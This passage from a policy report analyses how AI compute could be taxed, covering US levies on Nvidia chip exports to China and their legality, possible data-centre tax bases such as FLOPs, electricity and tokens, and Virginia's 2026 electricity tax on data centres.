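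Chinese buyers could easily use all of this themselves. They had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, about eight times the country's estimated annual output. A data centre in Malaysia that wanted to avoid a tax on Nvidia's chips would be competing with those buyers for Huawei's. For now, a moderate production tax would shift little business to Chinese foundries.

This could change while a tax is in force. If Chinese output doubled every year from the equivalent of 250,000 H200s, it would reach 4 million in 2030. That would be a large source of untaxed chips by today's standards, but possibly a small one by then. China's share of supply would rise only if its output grew faster than TSMC's. A production tax would help it do so by raising the price of the foreign chips that Huawei competes with, and a higher rate would help more.

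Limits on China's access to chipmaking machines matter more to a production tax than its exact rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated and using controls on these machines to stop more countries from making advanced chips. New chips are easier to track, and therefore to tax, when they come from a few places. But a tax high enough to slow AI would also give other countries a financial incentive to build their own foundries.

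## Taxing chips at export: the record of US charges on sales to China

The United States has twice tried to charge American chip companies for selling AI chips to China. The first charge, in August 2025, was 15% of revenue, and Nvidia's top lawyer has testified that the company never paid it. The second is a 25% tariff that took effect in January 2026. It had probably raised less than $250 million by late July, because Nvidia had shipped hardly any chips there.

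### The 15% share

Both charges arose from export controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which were less powerful than the chips the two companies sold elsewhere. In July it decided to allow the sales but did not issue the licences. On 6 August Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed with President Trump to give the government 15% of the company's revenue from H20 sales in China. The Commerce Department approved the licences two days later, according to the Tax Policy Center. AMD accepted the same terms. Trump said at a news conference that he had first asked for 20%.

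In December 2026 the news channel MS NOW reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had told Congress the company would not pay 15% of its H20 sales, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). The claim comes from Teter's interview under oath with members of two House committees on 2 December. The committees published the full transcript five days later, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026).

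The transcript supports the report. Gooding (2026), in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, quotes Teter as saying he refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing." Nvidia shipped some H20s, though not many, and on those "we didn't pay any 15 percent".

Teter has an interest in showing that Nvidia followed the law, but he was under oath, and the government appears to have published no receipts that contradict him. He spoke only for Nvidia, so AMD may have paid something.

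### The 25% deal

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the US government received 25%. AMD and Intel would get the same terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that he did not specify what the 25% applied to.

The rate seems to have come from bargaining. Huang told lawmakers a year later that Trump opened at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%, which Huang accepted (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Teter remembered Trump "casting around" and asking what a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25% would do to the business. Huang also said Nvidia would comply if the government wanted 25% on its more advanced Blackwell chips too.

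The administration still needed a way to collect the money. Teter had objected to the 15% share because the Constitution bans export taxes and a 2018 law bans fees for considering export licences. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the administration devised a tariff after Teter's warning. This newsletter, which relies on an account by the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, is a weak source, but the order of events is consistent with its report.

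### How an import tariff taxes an export

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the direct route to China doesn't pass through the United States. Two measures in January 2026 redirected sales to China through the United States. On 14 January Trump signed Proclamation 11002, which puts a 25% tariff on US imports of certain advanced chips. The next day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a new licensing rule. BIS had previously presumed that it should refuse licences for chips like the H200. It now considers each application on its merits, but only if the chips ship to China from the United States.

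Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States, pay the tariff, have an American laboratory test them and then send them to China. Every chip has to make the trip because one sent directly from Taiwan to China still faces the old presumption of refusal. Most accounts emphasise the testing requirement, but that alone would not force every chip through the United States, because the laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

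The proclamation also stops Nvidia from claiming drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often get when they re-export goods. Nvidia may still be able to avoid the tariff, however. Pillsbury notes that American customs law lets companies import goods for testing without paying duty if they post a bond and re-export the goods within a set period. If customs officers accepted H200s on those terms, the tariff would raise nothing.

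The exemptions for domestic use are so broad that the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the charge would apply to any chip that stays in the United States.

The definition of a taxable chip is also narrow. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), the tariff applies to a chip if its total processing performance is between 14,000 and 17,500 and its memory bandwidth is between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within both ranges, at about 15,800 and 4,800. A second pair of ranges covers AMD's MI325X. The H20 is outside both pairs, so the 15% share still has no basis in a tariff.

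The licensing rule covers a much wider range, up to a score of 21,000 and 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H200 with its memory slowed by about 6% would avoid the charge, saving 25% of the price, and could still get a licence. Nvidia has redesigned chips to fit export rules before. But it would have to sell the slower version to Americans first, because the licensing rule requires that the chip be on sale in the United States and limits shipments to China to half of what American customers buy.

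The tariff owed depends on the value that customs officers accept. At $24,000, a 2024 price for the H200, the 25% tariff is $6,000. If Nvidia could declare what it pays its manufacturers, the tariff would be much smaller, for the same reason that a tax on the foundry raises less than a tax on Nvidia's sales. Shipping complete servers would increase the tariff, because it also covers products that contain the chips. If a server costs 40% more than the chips inside it, a 25% tariff on the server equals 35% of the chips' value.

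### The legal arguments

There are three legal objections to the 25% charge. In each, the dispute is over whether a court should treat the charge as an import duty, which it formally is, or as a fee for permission to export.

The Constitution's Export Clause reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." It binds Congress as well as the president, so Congress could not authorize a charge that violates it. The Supreme Court has applied the clause broadly. It struck down a tax on bills of lading (the documents that accompany every shipment) and taxes on marine insurance for exports, because these fell on the process of exporting. But it upheld a corporate income tax that applied to an exporter in the same way as to other companies.

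The administration's defenders can argue that the 25% charge falls on imports, since it might conceivably apply to some chips for domestic use and would not apply to an H200 made in Arizona for a Chinese buyer. They could add that ordinary tariffs also apply to goods that importers later re-export, unless the law offers a refund. Opponents answer that the chips enter the United States only because the licensing rule requires it, so the tariff taxes goods already on their way to a foreign buyer.

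The detour may have made this problem worse. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, observes that some court decisions apply the clause only to goods that leave American soil. The clause might not have covered the 15% share on the H20, which is made in Taiwan and shipped from abroad, but the H200s leave from the United States.

A charge can survive the Export Clause if it is a user fee that pays for a government service. This defence looks weak here because the tariff rises with the chip's price, while a fee for processing a licence or inspecting a shipment would be roughly the same whatever the price.

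The second objection comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. The government can reply that it collects the tariff under a different law and through a different office. Dong calls this separation merely formal and argues that the tariff is the price of using the licensing channel. The words "in connection with" are broad enough to support her reading, but no court appears to have interpreted them.

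The third objection concerns Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product when they threaten national security. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that this power includes charging fees. In February 2026 the Court struck down Trump's tariffs under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but noted that Section 232 authorises duties. A chip tariff under Section 232 is therefore not unusual in itself.

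The Commerce Department found that the United States depends too much on foreign chips. A tariff on chips passing through the country to China does nothing to reduce that dependence, and the chips Americans depend on are exempt. Section 232 allows the government to tax imports in order to change them. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that the government is instead arranging imports so that it can tax them, and adds that the first deal with Nvidia came four months before the Commerce Department's findings. The tariff's defenders say it encourages companies to make these chips in the United States, and courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under Section 232.

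Dong also argues more generally that only Congress can levy taxes, and that a charge meant to raise general revenue is a tax whatever the president calls it. This applies most clearly to the 15% share, which had no statutory basis.

The opponents seem to have the stronger argument. The Supreme Court has held that a tax should be judged by how it works in practice, and this one falls almost entirely on chips going to China. Trump has also openly described it as a share of the sales. A court that deferred to him on national security could still rule for the government.

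### Who could sue

Nvidia and AMD have the clearest right to challenge the charge, but they have little reason to, because the government could refuse them export licences if they won. In *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax*, Fritz (2026) thinks companies also fear retaliation on other matters, and notes that Nvidia publicly welcomed the arrangement.

Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group and wants someone to bring a case, suggests many other plaintiffs, including Huawei, which now has to compete with the H200 in China. Cloud companies that rent computing to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could lose business if ByteDance buys its own chips. American buyers might wait longer or pay more for Nvidia's chips, and companies such as Apple compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity at TSMC. Each of these plaintiffs would have to show that the government would not have granted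 the licences without the payment, because the harm comes from the licences.

States could make a different claim, that the charge reduces their tax revenue. California, for example, taxes Nvidia's profits. But whether the state loses revenue depends on what would happen without the charge. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, Nvidia's profit is $30,000 with a free licence, $20,000 with the 25% charge and nothing without a licence. A judge might reasonably ask whether Nvidia would get a free licence or no licence if California won.

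The Congressional Research Service is less confident than Dong that anyone outside the chip companies could sue. The small number of shipments makes suing harder, because a plaintiff has to show a real injury. The only case the Service mentions is a Delaware suit by two Nvidia shareholders, who in January 2026 asked a court to let them see company records but did not ask it to cancel the charge.

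Congress could intervene without a lawsuit. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in January 2026, would require notice to Congress 30 days before BIS grants a licence for certain chips to China. In November the senior Democrats on the two committees that write tax law began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Democrats are in the minority and cannot change the law on their own.

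### Wider tariffs on chips

The chips that the January tariff exempts are worth far more than those it covers. In the same proclamation, Trump reserved the right to impose much broader tariffs on chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips, with lower rates for companies that invest in American production. He ordered officials to negotiate with other countries first and report by mid-April 2026, and to submit a report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July. Both dates have passed, and he does not appear to have imposed the broader tariffs.

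Under a January 2026 agreement with Taiwan, a Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the plant was finished, the limit would fall to 1.5 times. For a plant meant to process 20,000 wafers a month, that is 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. TSMC has by far the largest output that could be exempted, so a wider tariff might miss many of the chips it was meant to tax.

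A separate tariff will apply to Chinese chips under a law against unfair trade practices. The administration has delayed it until June 2027 and has not announced the rate. The tariff should have little effect on the price of AI compute, because American data centres buy their AI chips mainly from companies that manufacture in Taiwan.

### Forecasts and receipts

Wall Street forecast that the 15% share would raise about $2 billion, which implies sales to China of roughly $13 billion, but Teter said that Nvidia paid nothing.

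Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. At $24,000 each, the H200s would be worth about $13.9 billion, and the tariff on them would be $3.5 billion.

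But an approval does not mean the chips have shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes the underlying tables, dated 11 May 2026. They include 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as well as 75,000 AMD chips for each of four buyers. The tables list all of these approvals as not yet shipped.

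Shipments started soon afterwards but stayed tiny. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him saying the same of equivalent chips, which presumably include AMD's.

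The tariff on H200 chips for China raised at most about $220 million in the quarter to 26 July, if it applied to the full sale price. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that these chips made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. That is under $890 million, or fewer than about 37,000 chips at $24,000 each.

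| Charge | Sales in China | Amount for the government |
|---|---|---|
| 15% share, forecast in August 2025 | About $13 billion (implied) | About $2 billion |
| 15% share, Nvidia's actual payment | A small number of H20s | Nothing |
| 25% tariff, if Nvidia shipped every approved H200 | $13.9 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 25% tariff, on H200s shipped by 26 July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | Under $0.23 billion |

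The government does not appear to have published how much the tariff has collected, so the total could be much lower than the ceiling. The total probably hasn't grown much since July. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its August forecast for the following quarter, and secwatch.observer reports that it made the same assumption in November. These forecasts are cautious accounting and don't prove that Nvidia will sell nothing there. However, EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China altogether, despite holding some licences.

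Huang told lawmakers that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. A 25% charge on all of it would raise $25 billion a year. He was arguing for access to China, so he had reason to choose a large number, and most of that demand would be for newer chips than the H200.

### Why so few chips reached China

The 25% charge was probably not the main reason. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, after Trump announced the rate.

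China's government was a bigger obstacle. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that in August China was letting in a limited number of H200s, with ByteDance and Tencent among the first to receive them. Most of the chips the United States had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. The government wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, even though China's foundries make far fewer than those companies could use.

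The American rule relaxes licensing for chips that go to China, but a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces the old presumption of refusal. If China keeps most of the chips off the mainland, Chinese companies will have few places left to put them. Hong Kong may be one, since American export rules treat it as part of China.

US conditions also slowed sales. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers or take factory capacity from chips meant for them. The Chinese buyer must have security procedures and identify certain customers who use the chips remotely. Officials and companies spent part of early 2026 negotiating the details. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler sent draft conditions to Teter, who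 shared them with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance and then passed their edits back to the government.

### What the case can show about export levies

The H200 deal provides no evidence of how many sales a 25% export tax would prevent in a market where trade was already free. Trump lifted a near-total ban on the chip and imposed the charge together, so exports could only rise. Economists would usually measure the tax's effect by comparing sales with and without it, but without the deal, the ban would have stayed in place.

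Huang's acceptance of 25% also doesn't show what rate chip companies can bear, because that depends on whether they could sell the same chips elsewhere. On the imaginary chip that costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, Nvidia would make a profit at any rate below 75%, which is enough if the alternative is no sale. But if supply is short and another customer will pay $40,000 untaxed, Nvidia needs a Chinese buyer to pay about $53,300 to be equally well off after a 25% charge.

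It is also unknown who would have borne the charge, because too few sales took place. Dong reports that Nvidia warned it might not be able to "pass along all or any" of the 15% to its customers. That would make sense if Chinese buyers could turn to Huawei. But with orders for two million H200s and limited supply, Nvidia might have been able to pass on much of the 25%. With so few sales, the case also doesn't test Diamond and Mirrlees's point that a country with market power can profit by charging foreigners more.

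The US record offers some practical evidence about how to collect a chip tax. A licensing system already records the seller, the buyer and the number of chips, which is most of what a tax office needs. Customs officers can then collect the money at one point from two or three companies. Governments whose constitutions allow export taxes could tax the exports directly. Taiwan, where the shipments start, is the obvious candidate.

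The American workaround could spread to other goods. Fritz thinks the government could require medicines or rare earths to be tested in the United States before companies re-export them, and then charge a tariff when the goods arrive. If the courts don't strike down the chip tariff, presidents will have a way to tax some exports without Congress's approval. It would work only for goods that the government can require companies to ship through the United States. For AI chips, that depends on American export controls applying to chips made in Taiwan.

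A charge tied to a licence also gives the government a financial interest in approving it. At $6,000 a chip, approving 75,000 H200s for one company could bring the Treasury up to $450 million. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House China committee, objected to the first deal, saying that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". The Tax Policy Center warned that companies could use political influence to win exceptions their competitors don't get. The H200's low sales don't rule out that concern, because BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips and the Chinese government was among those holding them back.

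This conflict matters most to people who want a compute tax to slow AI. A tax on exports that were already legal would reduce the computing power foreign companies can afford. But the 25% charge came with permission to buy chips that China could not legally buy before, so even with a very high rate, the new policy would have been looser than the one it replaced.

A rival country can also cut off the revenue from exports at any time by blocking the goods, and China had good reasons to block US chips even before the tariff gave it another. Revenue from domestic data centres is more secure, because the government can count on them staying in its jurisdiction for at least a few years.

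## What a data-centre levy could measure

Lawmakers and researchers have suggested at least seven things a data-centre levy could measure. These tax bases differ in who keeps the records and how much computing they cover.

| Tax base | Where the number comes from | Covers training and inference? | Covers a company's own use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Delivery records and a count on site | Both | Yes |
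| Chip-hours | Scheduling logs and rental bills | Both | Yes, if the company keeps honest logs |
| FLOPs | Counters on the chip, or the developer's estimate | Both | Yes, if nobody tampers with the counters |
| Electricity | The utility's meter | Both | Yes |
| Cloud purchases | Invoices for rented computing | Both | No |
| Gross receipts | The seller's accounts | Both, when a customer pays for them | Only if the law assigns it a value |
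| Tokens | The AI company's billing logs | Inference only | Only if the law counts unbilled tokens |

### Chips and the hours they run

Installed chips are the easiest to count, because an inspector can compare the serial numbers in a building with delivery records. A levy on them charges the same for an idle chip as for a busy one, and a company can reduce its bill by replacing old chips with fewer, more powerful ones. If the law counts chips on one day of the year, companies will also retire old chips just before that day, so an average over the year would be harder to manipulate.

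A tax on chip-hours would charge only for the time a chip is in use. Cloud companies already bill this way, and data centres use scheduling software that records which job had which chips and for how long. A company can lower its chip-hours by getting more work out of each one, and there seems to be plenty of room for that. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) reports that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged only about 20% of the chips' maximum speed, when 35–50% is considered healthy. A company that went from 20% to 40% would legally halve both its chip-hours and its tax for the same training run.

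### Counting operations

A tax on FLOPs is the most literal kind of compute tax. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, have built a meter that could supply much of the data. An Nvidia GPU does nearly all its AI calculations in circuits called tensor cores, and a counter on the chip records how much of the time they are busy. The chip also reports its clock speed, $f$. Multiplying the two gives the share of the chip's maximum speed that a job uses:

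$$\text{utilisation} = \text{share of time busy} \times \frac{f}{f_{\max}}.$$

If a chip's tensor cores are busy half the time and its clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is 40%. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 40% it does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A company couldn't usefully hide work in the chip's other circuits, which are about 16 times slower.

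A company could, however, misreport the length of the numbers it uses. An H100 does twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and this counter doesn't distinguish between them. A company that used 8-bit numbers but declared 16-bit ones would halve its tax. The government could remove this incentive by multiplying each operation by the length of its numbers in bits, as the US export rules do, because both declarations would then give the same total.

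In controlled tests on matrix multiplications of known size, the meter came within 2 percentage points of the true utilisation at least 95% of the time, after a correction for wasted operations. Across 608 real training jobs, its readings differed from the training software's own figures by an average of 6.2 percentage points. Typical utilisation was only about 25%, so the tax on a single job could be wrong by about a quarter.

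Over all 608 jobs the averages almost matched, at 25.0% and 25.1%, and the average matters more for an annual tax return than the result for any single job. But the match was partly luck, because the software had overcounted in some jobs. In one, it counted about three times the correct number of FLOPs and reported 54% utilisation, while the meter showed 26%. After Pedersen and colleagues corrected the count, the software's figure fell to 18%.

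Unlike anyone in that study, a taxpayer would gain from a lower number. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that today's GPUs provide few readings an outsider can trust, and that a skilled owner can modify the chips.

The alternative is to ask developers for an estimate. The EU already does this for training, because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs carries systemic risk (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. That margin is reasonable for deciding whether a model is above a threshold, but under a tax, a company that used 130 units of compute could report 100, stay within the margin and pay 23% less than it owed.

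The guidelines also let developers leave out safety tests and exploratory research. A tax with the same rules would miss a lot of compute, because experiments can use more of it than final training runs.

### Electricity

The utility's meter is probably the most trustworthy record, because the taxpayer doesn't keep it. A data centre that generates its own power would need a separate meter.

Companies can reduce their electricity use by buying more efficient chips or better cooling. They can also spread the same work over more chips and run each one more slowly. A chip's power use rises faster than its speed, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, so each operation takes less electricity at a lower speed. But with chips at $40,000 each, a tax of a cent or two per kilowatt-hour is unlikely to persuade anyone to buy extra chips to run them slowly.

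Electricity is only a rough guide to FLOPs because the number of operations per kilowatt-hour changes with a chip's speed, temperature and wear, and with the type of calculation. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) predicted power use from FLOPs with an average error of 11.5%, while predictions from the chips' rated power were off by 27–37%. An inspector working in the other direction, from a power meter to FLOPs, would presumably do no better than 11.5%. The inspector could still catch a company that reported only half its computing, but could not settle a dispute over a tenth of it.

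### Faivre and Cen's three designs

Faivre and Cen compare three taxes aimed at the strain that data centres put on power and water supplies, and find a weakness in each.

A tax on tokens or model requests would discourage wasteful use. But it would miss most of the computing used to build models, and companies could shift work to systems that don't charge by the token.

A tax on purchases of data-centre computing would apply to training as well. Faivre and Cen lean towards a percentage of the bill rather than a fixed sum per hour, because an hour on the newest chips is worth more than an hour on old ones. But large companies could avoid the tax by building their own data centres. Hyperscalers already own most of the world's AI compute, so much of the computing they do for themselves would be exempt from the start.

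Faivre and Cen suggest taxing internal use too, but think this makes sense only with a fixed sum per unit, since a company doesn't bill itself. That seems too strict. American excise law already has rules for pricing goods that a manufacturer uses itself, and Senator Wyden's proposed tax on data-centre receipts has a comparable rule for computing.

An excise on electricity and water would cover everything on the site. Faivre and Cen object that the data-centre operator would owe it, although AI developers and their customers create the demand. This is a minor problem if operators can raise their rents, but a bigger one where long contracts fix them. All three taxes could also push computing elsewhere, though a tax based on customers' location is harder to escape by moving servers.

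A tax on gross AI receipts, which is not one of the three designs, has a similar weakness because a company can lower its taxable receipts by bundling AI into other products. If an office-software company adds an AI assistant and raises its subscription from $20 to $25, the AI receipts could be anything from $5 to $25. A search engine that answers questions with AI but earns its money from advertising may report none.

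### Whether tokens track value

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that tokens are a steadier measure of economic value than FLOPs. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the FLOPs. The website is worth as much as before and replaces as much of a programmer's work. A tax on FLOPs would fall by half, while a tax on tokens would stay the same.

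This is a good argument for a fixed sum per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the bill, such as 10 cents on a $1 charge. If competition forces the developer to pass on its savings and the price halves, the tax per token halves too. A fixed sum has the opposite problem, because it takes a larger share of the price as the price falls. Ten cents per million tokens is 5% of a $2 price, but 50% of a 20-cent price.

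The number of tokens in a task isn't stable either. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the customer may never see it. Suppose the website now takes 1,000 visible tokens and 4,000 hidden ones. If a fixed tax per token covers all of them, the tax is five times what it was for the same website. If it covers only the visible ones, most of the model's work goes untaxed. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors still need reliable ways to estimate hidden tokens from outside. A tax set as a percentage of the bill handles hidden tokens better, because the price has to cover the work that produces them.

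Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, cause another problem because two of them can divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Under a fixed tax per token, a company that switched to a tokeniser producing 20% fewer tokens would pay 20% less on the same text. Irwin and colleagues don't mind this much, since they expect the switch to save energy. They worry more about languages, because a sentence that takes twice as many tokens in one language as in another would be taxed twice as heavily. They would set separate rates for different models and languages, which officials would have to keep revising. A percentage tax avoids most of that work, but it is effectively a sales tax on AI services that hardly depends on token counts.

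Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check AI companies' token counts against the cloud companies' own logs. Where Google runs its own models in its own data centres, it would be checking its own counts. If this check failed, officials would charge a standard amount based on average use of the model, and as a last resort auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. For now only the audits would work, because researchers have not solved the technical problems with the other two methods.

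The bigger difficulty is who would pay. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid distorting business purchases. But one of their main reasons for the tax is that AI may replace workers, and most workers are employed by businesses. A firm that replaced its clerks with a chatbot would owe nothing on the chatbot's tokens. A firm that downloaded a free model and ran it on its own chips wouldn't be buying tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding such firms through a register of advanced GPUs, which a tax on installed chips would also need. They accept that FLOPs may be easier to audit, and are open to both taxes.

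### One company under each tax

Suppose an AI company owns 10,000 of the imaginary $40,000 chips. It spends its first year training a model and sells nothing. In the second year it uses all the chips to serve customers, who buy 100 trillion tokens at $2 per million, for a total of $200 million. In the third year, better software halves the computing each token needs and competition halves the price. Customers buy the same number of tokens, so the chips are idle half the time.

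Each tax rate below would raise about $10 million in the second year, except the rate on cloud purchases. The chips are equally busy in the first two years, and an idle chip uses a fifth as much electricity as a busy one.

| Tax | Year 1: training | Year 2: selling access | Year 3: half the computing, half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per installed chip | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
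| 11.4 cents per chip-hour in use | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Fixed sum per FLOP | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | $10 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| 5% of cloud purchases | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5% of gross receipts | Nothing | $10 million | $5 million |
| 5% of the price of tokens | Nothing | $10 million | $5 million |
| 10 cents per million tokens | Nothing | $10 million | $10 million |

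The taxes on chips, FLOPs and electricity apply a year before the company has any customers. That timing suits someone who wants to slow the development of new models. It makes less sense for a replacement for taxes on wages, because a model in training hasn't replaced any workers yet. The company would still have paid $10 million in tax even if the model failed and it never sold anything.

If the company rented the same chips for $150 million a year, the 5% tax on cloud purchases would collect $7.5 million in each of the first two years. If instead it owned the chips but used the model only in its own search engine, the taxes on receipts and tokens would collect nothing unless the law put a value on internal use. The taxes on chips, FLOPs and electricity would not change.

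### Telling AI from other computing

Some taxes would also depend on what the chips are used for. A government might tax training more heavily than inference, or exempt uses such as weather forecasting. Researchers have tested several ways to check this, mostly with international agreements on AI in mind.

The cheapest method uses sensors already on the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded power, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second on nine types of GPU. A program could use these readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

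Even that may not be enough for a tax. The program catches about 99% of training but mistakes about 3% of other work for training. If a company spent 900 of every 1,000 chip-hours on inference and 100 on training, the program would count about 126 hours as training, and a tax on training would be 26% too high. Accuracy also fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. An operator could also feed false readings to the tax office.

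Readings from a probe outside the chip are harder to falsify. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a probe clamped around the power cables of an H200, which was used to separate training, inference and 25 kinds of non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. Even with a 28% slowdown, a company would need about 39% more chip time, which isn't worth it to avoid a 10% tax. However, some of the disguises mix training with fake inference, and a company with real customers would lose less by using real inference instead.

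Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work an operator said it would do and looked for anything different. This method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. But the operator can spoil the original recording by adding training to it. Adding a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes used to set the alarm made one kind of hidden training undetectable.

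Both experiments used a single chip, and a tax office would prefer one meter for a whole building. Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Over a full day, the best disguise still failed in at least 87% of runs, and in small-scale tests it required roughly two to four times as much computing. But other equipment with a similar rhythm also set off the detector, and detecting training doesn't establish how much tax is due.

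Sensors can't determine what the law should count as AI. A neural network that predicts the weather is AI by any technical definition, and training it probably produces much the same sensor readings as training a chatbot. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to run a search engine counts, since companies train models on data from people's searches. Companies will try to describe their work as falling outside whatever definition the law adopts.

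One of Faivre and Cen's suggestions is to tax all of a company's data-centre activity if it advertises an AI product. This would discourage exaggerated claims about AI, but an email provider that advertised an AI writing assistant would owe tax on all its servers. It could avoid that by dropping the word "AI" or moving the assistant into a separate company.

They also suggest taxing something that needs no definition of AI, such as all the electricity a data centre uses. That tax would cover email and online banking too. A compromise would be to tax only the electricity used by AI chips, defined much as they are in the export rules. Built-in sensors measure a GPU's power use to within about 5%, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), though separate meters on the racks would be harder to tamper with. A tax on AI chips' electricity would still cover weather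 forecasters who used the chips and miss anyone who ran a small model on ordinary processors. But an inspector could check which chips were in a rack without deciding what they were for.

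## Data-centre taxes enacted and proposed

On 1 July 2026 Virginia began charging data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use, the first tax of its kind in the United States. Democrats in Congress have proposed taxing data centres' receipts, electricity and emissions and ending some of their tax breaks, but none of these proposals is law.

### Virginia's electricity tax

Northern Virginia is the world's largest data-centre market, with 13% of reported global capacity, according to *Data Centers in Virginia*, a report by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC.

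Virginia's legislature approved the tax on 22 June as part of the state budget, according to LexBlog's *Virginia legislature approves tax on data center electricity consumption* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) expires after two years. It applies to data centres with equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling, enough to run about 350 of the hypothetical $40,000 chips. It excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications.

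When several companies share a data centre, the one that pays the electricity bill owes the tax. A landlord that buys power for its tenants' servers therefore has to recover the tax through the rent, which an old lease may not allow. Data centres that generate their own electricity pay the same rate on it, so they cannot avoid the tax by installing gas turbines on site.

Virginia can keep at most $600 million a year from the tax and must refund any excess to the operators in proportion to what they paid. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, calculates that a large data centre with a maximum load of 100 megawatts would owe about $8.7 million a year before any refund. The state budget assumes that the tax will raise the full $600 million in both years. Raising that much would require 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity use a year, or an average load of 6.23 gigawatts.

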